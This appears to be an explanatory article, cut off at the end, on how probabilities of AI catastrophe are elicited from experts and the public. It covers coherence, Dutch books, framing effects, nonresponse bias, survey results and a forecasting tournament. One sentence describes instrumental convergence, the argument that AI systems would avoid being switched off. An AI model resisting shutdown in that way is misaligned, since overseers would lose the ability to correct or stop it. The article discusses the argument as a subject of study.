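# Eliciting expert probabilities of AI catastrophe: direct questions, hypothetical choices and inconsistent answers

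## What an expert's probability of AI catastrophe is

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have answered a series of surveys since 2016 about what they expect of the technology, including how likely it is to end in disaster. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the 2023 round, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences the year before answered. One question was how likely they thought AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard.

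An answer of 5% is a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief in a claim expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express one. The number means little until it is clear which event it refers to, and public discussion of AI risk is imprecise about this.

### Extinction, disempowerment and disasters that people survive

Human extinction means that nobody is left. The survey's word "disempowerment" adds outcomes in which people are alive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. A disaster that kills a million people is a different event, since humanity survives it. Some harms that experts forecast need not kill anyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies will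 slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

Some of these events contain others, which limits the probabilities a person can sensibly give. Someone who gives 5% to "extinction or disempowerment" can give at most 5% to extinction. The probabilities of disempowerment and of a given death toll don't limit each other in this way, because people could lose control of their future without mass killing.

Widely quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe can measure different things, though they often appear side by side as if they measured one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". It also cites a 10–25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".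 Either description could cover outcomes that some people survive as well as extinction. The same passage reports that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, conditional on the arrival of AI that can outperform humans at all tasks. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster if such AI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by then, gives only a 5% chance of that disaster happening this century.

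The popular shorthand "p(doom)" is similarly ambiguous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it in the main text as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, and in a footnote, quoting Wikipedia, as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". It lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, but a reader cannot tell which description that figure refers to.

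Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that "existential" and "catastrophic" risk have no universal, precise definition. They add that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do about it, and a high estimate may prompt precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. Unless an assessment states otherwise, they read it as assuming that people will stay about as committed to prevention as they were when it was made.

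### Why there is no frequency to look up

Many familiar probabilities come from counting. Geologists can work out the annual chance of a very large volcanic eruption from the record of past ones. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which the event occurs.

Human extinction has never happened, so it has no relative frequency, and a single case would not supply a useful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose relative frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this limit and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. By his standard, the survey question about extinction has no meaningful answer.

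Humanity's long survival carries some information about extinction risk, but little about the risk from AI, because no past century contained powerful AI. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that something which has happened N times running will happen once more at (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 100 centuries of survival, that gives a 101/102 chance of surviving the next one, or about a 1% chance of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the same 10,000 years to argue that nature is unlikely to cause human extinction in the coming century, and that human activity would almost certainly be the cause if extinction came. If one counts only centuries in which machines outperformed people at everything, N is 0 and Laplace's formula gives one half, which is its default in the absence of data.

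The record is also biased, because a catastrophe that leaves no observers can't be recorded. Observers will therefore always find fewer such events in their past than the true risk would suggest. Rowe and Beard call this the anthropic shadow.

For these reasons, Rowe and Beard report, almost all scholars of existential risk accept the subjective, or Bayesian, notion of probability, in which a probability expresses a person's judgement given what they know. Outside the field, some public health policy makers still prefer frequencies.

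### Belief as a disposition to choose

A degree of belief is hard to observe, so "I'm 6% sure" could be an empty phrase. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926), the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti (1930s) and the American statistician Leonard Savage (1954) gave such statements meaning by tying degrees of belief to choices.

De Finetti's version is the simplest. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a person thinks $6 is the fair price, and would either buy or sell the ticket at that price, their probability for the event is 6%. They must be willing to do both because a buyer has a motive to name a low price and a seller a high one, while someone who could end up either buying or selling has no motive to do either.

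Money is an awkward yardstick, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore measured the prizes by how much the person wants them, that is, by their utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if the claim X is true and C if it is false. Writing u for utility, the person's probability for X is then

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

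With utilities of 100 for B, 0 for C and 6 for A, this is 0.06, the same result as with the ticket. Savage likewise derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among options, provided those preferences meet certain consistency conditions.

These accounts share the view that a probability is a disposition to make certain choices if the options came up, so an expert can have one without ever placing a bet. Ramsey thought that people bet in a broader sense all the time. For example, he thought that a person who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

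The definition assumes, perhaps wrongly, that there is exactly one fair price. An expert might buy the $100 ticket only below $2 and sell it only above $10, and a survey that accepts only one number would not record this gap. Betting on extinction raises another problem, because nobody would be left to collect. A disaster with survivors avoids this problem, so it better shows how the rules of probability apply to a person's beliefs.

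### Coherence and a Dutch book

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory. No probability may be less than 0, and a claim that is bound to be true has probability 1. The remaining basic rule, additivity, is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose an expert is asked about the probability of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2040. The cause could be loss of control, where an AI system does the damage against the wishes of the people running it, or misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. Assume that these are the only possible causes and that they are mutually exclusive. The expert gives 6% for loss of control, 3% for misuse and 5% for "either", but additivity requires the last figure to be 9%, the sum of the first two.

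A bookmaker can exploit this slip with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the expert's stated probabilities but together lose the expert money whatever happens. At 6% and 3%, the expert should be willing to pay $6 for a $100 ticket on loss of control and $3 for one on misuse. At 5%, the expert should be willing to sell the bookmaker a $100 ticket on "either" for $5. The expert then pays $9 for the first two tickets and receives only $5 for the third.

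| By 2040 | Loss-of-control ticket, bought at $6 | Misuse ticket, bought at $3 | "Either" ticket, sold at $5 | Expert's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster through loss of control | +$94 | −$3 | −$95 | −$4 |
| Disaster through misuse | −$6 | +$97 | −$95 | −$4 |
| No such disaster | −$6 | −$3 | +$5 | −$4 |

The loss is the $100 stake multiplied by the gap between 9% and 5%. If the expert had said 12% for "either", the bookmaker would have reversed every trade and won $3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general proof, which covers every violation of the basic rules.

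The expert's answers are inconsistent even if the routes overlap and adding 6% and 3% counts some disasters twice. "Either" includes every disaster that comes through loss of control, so its probability must be at least the 6% given for loss of control alone, but the expert gave 5%.

Nobody runs Dutch books against survey respondents, and the expert could always decline to bet. A careless bookmaker might also take the wrong side of each trade and hand the expert a sure $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the problem with incoherence cannot be that it will actually cost money. Ramsey pointed to a more basic problem, which is that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented. The two separate tickets pay the same as the single ticket on "either" in every row of the table, yet the expert values the pair at $9 and the single ticket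 at $5. Anyone who wants to use the expert's opinion has two figures for one event and cannot tell from the figures alone which to believe.

Full coherence is also a very demanding standard, because it requires certainty about every logical truth, including ones a sensible person has never worked out. An expert who answers related questions several pages apart may not notice the connection.

### Coherence is not accuracy

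John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if a person's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. An expert who answers 6%, 3% and 9% passes this test, and so does one who answers 60%, 30% and 90%. We therefore can't use the rules to tell which of the two is closer to the truth.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events given those probabilities occur. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of two hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about twenty of them happen. Ramsey made a similar point about how confident a person should be that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. He thought the best figure was in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A forecaster with a good record on hundreds of unrelated questions can still give three answers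 that are inconsistent with one another.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. People take a weather forecaster's 10% seriously partly because rain forecasts can be checked every day. No AI researcher has a comparable record on catastrophes, and Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting. Forecasts of survivable harms are easier to score. For example, anyone will be able to check answers to the question about democracies against a published index in 2040. An accurate answer would be some evidence of good judgement, but only indirect evidence about an estimate of extinction.

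Some uses of an expert's probability require more accuracy than others. Rowe and Beard observe that weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution needs an accurate probability, while deciding which of two risks to tackle first may require only knowing which is more likely.

### Contradiction, framing and disagreement

People call experts' answers inconsistent for three quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

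One problem is that a single expert's answers can contradict each other, as with 6%, 3% and 5%. Arithmetic is enough to detect this, so there is no need to wait until 2040 or consult another expert.

Another is a framing effect, in which a change in wording or response format changes the answer even though the question's meaning stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a development would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The date with a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Each respondent saw only one format, so the evidence comes from comparing randomly chosen groups, and no one gave conflicting answers. The comparison shows that the format affects answers, but not which format gives better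 ones. It can also be unclear whether a rewording has kept the meaning. Asking about all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" moved the date by about 70 years, which Grace and colleagues count as a framing effect only insofar as the two questions describe the same event.

Experts also disagree with one another. If one says 1% and another says 50%, each may still be coherent and give the same answer under any wording. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest.

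Survey results can differ both because respondents hold different opinions and because the questions are asked differently. At the Harvard event, the audience's average before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, both of which could produce real differences of opinion. But the Harvard form also had people tick a range, whereas the researchers had typed a number, and it added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", which may have changed the question. We can't tell from the two averages alone how much each cause contributed.

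Anyone who wants to use such probabilities therefore has to decide how to elicit them. They can ask experts a direct question about the percentage, or use choice-based elicitation and infer it from the bets or actions each expert would prefer. They also have to decide what to do when the answers contradict one another, change with the wording or differ from expert to expert.

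## Asking AI researchers for the number

The simplest way to elicit a probability is to ask for it directly. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, has done this in four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the 2023 round.

A fourth round has since updated those figures. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The rounds closely resemble one another, so most of what Grace and colleagues report about the 2023 methods also helps in interpreting the newer answers.

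### Recruiting and questioning the researchers

The survey team invites people who have published AI research, whatever they think about its risks. For the 2023 round it collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal, including the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15% of those with working addresses. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients answered. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

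To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered 5% of the 2023 addresses $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Mentioning extinction might have attracted people who worry about it and put off people who don't.

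The team also tested questions in interviews. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, test respondents said aloud how they interpreted each question and how they were arriving at an answer. These interviews can reveal that people misread a question, but they are less useful for finding out whether people who understand the question have any good way of answering it.

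The full questionnaire is too long for one person, so each respondent gets a random selection of questions and, where a question has several versions, a randomly chosen version. The groups that see different versions should therefore hold similar opinions on average, and a large difference between their answers suggests that the wording caused it. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the best-known extinction question because about half of them never saw that version. At least 90% of the people who saw a given standard question answered it.

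### Three versions of the extinction question

In all three versions, researchers estimate the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version gives "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit. Another adds "within the next 100 years". The third gives "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, which seems to leave out people deliberately using AI to kill.

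| Version in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The general version includes a catastrophe within 100 years, so the probability of the latter can't be higher, and the answers are consistent with this. Loss of control is also only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, but the median answer for it was higher, at 10% compared with 5% for the general version.

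No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The difference may be partly chance. The shares giving at least 10% differ by four percentage points, about 1.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a random difference between groups this large). However, the same two versions also differed in 2022, with medians of 10% and 5%, though the groups were much smaller. If the effect is real, naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely a catastrophe would be if people were unable to control AI, which is probably a larger number.

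Every respondent also got a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 2,704 people who answered, the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

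That mean is surprisingly low next to the general version's 16.2%. The question assumes that very powerful AI arrives, and it includes extremely bad outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment, both of which should raise the figure. The general version also covers catastrophes from weaker AI systems, but these would have to account for about 7 of the 16 percentage points to explain the gap. Respondents had to divide 100% among five boxes, which may have lowered the figure. Nearly everyone answered both this question and one of the other three, so some respondents probably gave two inconsistent figures.

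AI Impacts describes the finding of at least 5% as robust across all four questions. That is true of the medians, but the means vary much more from question to question.

### Why the median and the mean differ

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't depend on how far above it the highest ones are. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so very high answers can raise it a lot. A probability of catastrophe can be up to 95 percentage points above 5%, but at most 5 points below it.

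Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 75%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%, and the mean is 16.3%. Both are close to the survey's real figures. The two highest answers make up 125 of the 179 points in the total. If they had been 20% and 25%, the mean would have been 9% and the median still 5%.

People asked for a percentage also tend to choose round numbers. Every median for the survey's extinction-related questions from 2016 to 2023 was exactly 5% or 10%. When many answers sit on a few values, the median can stay the same while opinion shifts, then change abruptly. If the sixth researcher in the example changes their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises only from 16.3% to 16.7%.

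Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, although the share of respondents giving at least 10%, taking the three versions together, rose only from about 47% to 51%. That small rise was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

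The same 2024 answers varied widely. According to Portfolio, 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or more, while nearly half put it below 10%, so neither the median nor the mean describes a view that most researchers share.

Many respondents who answer 0% probably mean that the chance is too small to bother with. Taken literally, the answer means that a catastrophe is impossible, and someone who believed that could never rationally revise it in response to evidence. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that correcting them would hardly affect the median or the mean. In the example, replacing the 0% with 0.001% changes the mean by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The correction would matter to someone who needs to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, and for that purpose asking for odds may work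 better than asking for a percentage.

### Dates that depend on the response format

The survey's clearest framing effects are on dates, such as the gap between 17 and 34 years for machines that can do every task. Respondents in the "fixed-probabilities" format said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those in the "fixed-years" format gave the chance that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. They counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

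People in the fixed-years format didn't have to name a year for the 50% point, so that date depends more on the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Still, the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference isn't limited to one sample. One possible explanation is that people who read "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" take these to be reasonable periods to consider and spread their probabilities across them.

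Some individual answers were also incoherent. The chance that something happens within 20 years can't be lower than the chance that it happens within 10, because the longer period includes the shorter one. But in the 2023 survey, 206 respondents, about one in thirteen, gave probabilities that fell over time, in 555 answers about various milestones. In another group of answers, from 67 people, the three probabilities added up to 100%, as if the respondents thought they were dividing a total among the dates. Grace and colleagues left all of these answers out of the analysis.

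These respondents work in a mathematical field, so the slips are more likely to come from haste or misreading than from ignorance of probability. They are easy to catch because the answers come in sets of three that can be checked against each other. A single percentage for extinction can't be checked this way. The team had to exclude only two extinction answers, both for falling outside the range 0 to 100, but a respondent who misread the question would usually still have typed a number within that range.

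### "All tasks" against "all occupations"

The other large framing effect is harder to reconcile with logic. In 2023, the forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Both questions required unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents had to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

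An occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people can, then they can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations therefore can't be later than the date for all tasks, and for any year t

P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t).

If the right-hand side reaches 50% in 2047, the left-hand side must have reached 50% by then. It could do so earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. But the forecasts put the left-hand side's 50% date 69 years later, in 2116.

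One difference between the questions could partly reconcile the answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a person who fears a war or a collapse could consistently give a later date for occupations. But they would have to think such a disruption fairly likely. Suppose they give an 80% chance to all tasks by 2115 if there is no disruption. Their chance for all occupations by 2115 must then be at least 80% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. It can be below 50% only if they think a major disruption is more than 37.5% likely.

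The order of the questions may also have contributed to the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in general. If this explains the gap, the date for tasks is too early because respondents overlooked the hardest ones. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

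According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results on the forum LessWrong, some respondents got the question about tasks and others the one about occupations. The analysis used 1,714 answers to the first and 774 to the second. A researcher who saw both questions side by side might well have changed one of the answers. The groups were random, so it is very unlikely that one of them happened to expect much slower progress. Similar researchers therefore give incompatible forecasts depending on which question they are asked.

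The gap has persisted. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, which leaves 56 years between them.

If a catastrophe estimate is conditional on AI outperforming people at everything, the risk by a given year also depends on the chance that such AI has arrived by then. For 2070, that chance is above 50% in the forecasts for tasks and below 50% in the forecasts for occupations, so the final figure depends on which wording is used.

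### Vague outcomes and leading questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to framing the survey's questions around extinction. It connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat, and reports critics' complaint that this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

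A direct question can get a number from someone who would never have raised the subject. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, since a person can think that a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

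AI Impacts answers the charge that the questionnaire dwells on extinction by pointing out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. It also denies that the survey aims to please its funders, which include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent paying respondents to attract a wider range of people.

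A more serious problem, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the outcome is vague. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so if a respondent answers 5%, nobody can tell how much of that is for extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low, because some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Headlines that call the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

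Respondents may also differ over what counts as "permanent and severe". One might include a world in which companies run by AI make all the important decisions but people live comfortably, and another might not, so their answers could differ even if they expected the same future. The survey contains no concrete scenario that would settle the matter.

Verbal and numerical questions can leave readers with opposite impressions of what researchers think. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics called it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In Grace's survey of the same year, a majority gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The surveys covered different fields, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance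 may well not call it "plausible".

### Who chooses to answer

In 2023, 85% of the people who received an invitation didn't take part, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer, the survey will overstate how common their worry is.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, gave an example of how large the effect could be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. He supposed that 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar, and that such people are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If s is their share among respondents and r is how many times likelier they are to respond, their share among all the invited researchers is

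s / (s + r(1 − s)).

With s at 0.4 and r at 3, this comes to about 18%, close to the 20% that Christiano gave. He thought this would significantly revise the results.

A much smaller difference in willingness to respond could affect the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, then by the same formula they would be a minority of all invited researchers, and the true median would be below 5%.

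AI Impacts thinks a large bias is unlikely. The invitation was vague, so most people didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything, but extinction appeared only on the third page they could look at. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the medians for extinction would still have been 5%.

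The team also looked at respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This is good evidence that committed campaigners don't account for the result. It is weaker evidence against a difference of 1.4 times, because people who have thought little about the future of AI can still differ in how much a survey about it appeals to them. Response rates varied by about this much between some groups. Women, for example, responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, which limits their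 effect on the total. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also responded less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate would bias the result downward.

Grace and colleagues' results can also be checked against a 2019 survey they cite, in which Baobao Zhang and others questioned researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. About 20% responded. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys. Both figures are low but well above zero, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much the result can depend on who runs a survey and who answers it.

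Another limit is that the survey draws its invitees from conferences where leading AI companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies. These researchers work most closely with the strongest systems, though they also have a financial interest in them.

### How much respondents know about the risk

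Experts in AI aren't necessarily experts in how AI might cause a catastrophe. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the basic arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The participants least concerned about the risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

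Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people more worried, or equally that people who are already worried look for the arguments while those who find the idea far-fetched don't bother. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and 111 people is a small sample.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

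People who had given the subject little thought gave a median of 5%, much the same answer as everyone else. This counts against the suspicion that campaigners have skewed the sample, but it also suggests that the answer may owe little to expertise. "5%" is a natural figure to give when one thinks something is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out.

AI Impacts says that people should treat the figures as rough estimates, and doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts. It defends asking by pointing out that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which the survey shows is false. It adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up a technology or to regulate it already relies on some view of how dangerous it is. Grace would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes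 the decision.

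## Small probabilities: percentages, odds and comparison with known risks

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 can't express that as a whole percentage. The nearest choices are 0%, which is too low, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The expert could type 0.01%, but few people think in hundredths of a percent. The percentages people see in daily life, such as the chance of rain or a candidate's chance of winning, mostly lie between 1 and 99.

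Asking for a "1 in X" chance tends to produce lower answers. Respondents fill in X themselves, and each zero they add divides the probability by ten. Someone who just means "very unlikely" may write a million as readily as a thousand, because people mostly know this format from lotteries and freak accidents. Examples next to the question can also act as anchors, drawing answers towards their values.

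These influences can change the answer by several orders of magnitude when the probability is very small. The most striking evidence comes from a survey of the public that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some summaries swap the two numbers. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The experts typically worked on the risks in university departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

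Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either experts or superforecasters, and later the experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Since the institute couldn't pay them for being right about 2100, it tried bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

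The questions defined the disasters more precisely than the survey by Grace and colleagues did. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the institute's research director explains to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. "Extinction" included a fall in the world population to about 5,000 people, as the forum writer Vasco Grilo notes in a comment on Morris's post.

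The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Experts gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The size of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The experts' median probability of extinction through nuclear war was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a gap of about half a point, compared with 2.6 points for AI. As a ratio, the disagreement is nearly the same for both risks, since the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'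 for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments that could wait more than a week for a reply. The mix of participants may also explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction.

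Outcomes so far don't show which group is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Progress in AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. However, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

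A few dozen outcomes are too few to show whether a forecaster can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-a-million chance. If independent events each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, it takes about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance that at least one happens.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts, says they came largely from the UK and the US. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for extinction by 2100, close to the experts' figure.

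In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. They also saw ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median answer of the public | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 5% | 2% |
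| As "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the new median implies that a person is fifty times as likely to die from lightning as humanity is to die out by 2100.

Neither figure is very reliable. If the risk stayed constant, a 1-in-15-million chance by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Few mammal species have lasted more than several million years, so that risk estimate looks too low even if nature were the only danger. At 5%, humanity could expect to last about 1,500 years. Dangerous new technology could make that reasonable, but such a large shift between the two figures suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

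The ratio of AI's median to the median for all extinction changed much less, from 40% in the first version to 50% in the second. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but respondents seem to have had a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of them is.

The follow-up can't show what caused the fall, because it changed two things at once. Respondents switched from percentages to odds, and they also saw examples of very unlikely events. A full experiment would need four groups, of which the institute has published two for this question:

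| | Without the examples | With the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | No result |
| "1 in X" | No result | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose that switching to odds alone divides the median by F, that adding the examples alone divides it by E, and that using both has a further effect I. The two known results then give only

F × E × I = 750,000.

Either the odds format or the examples could account for nearly all of this. Results for the two empty cells would be enough to work out all three factors.

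A reader commenting on the institute's announcement proposed a version of this experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be the main cause.

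### Whether experts would shift as much

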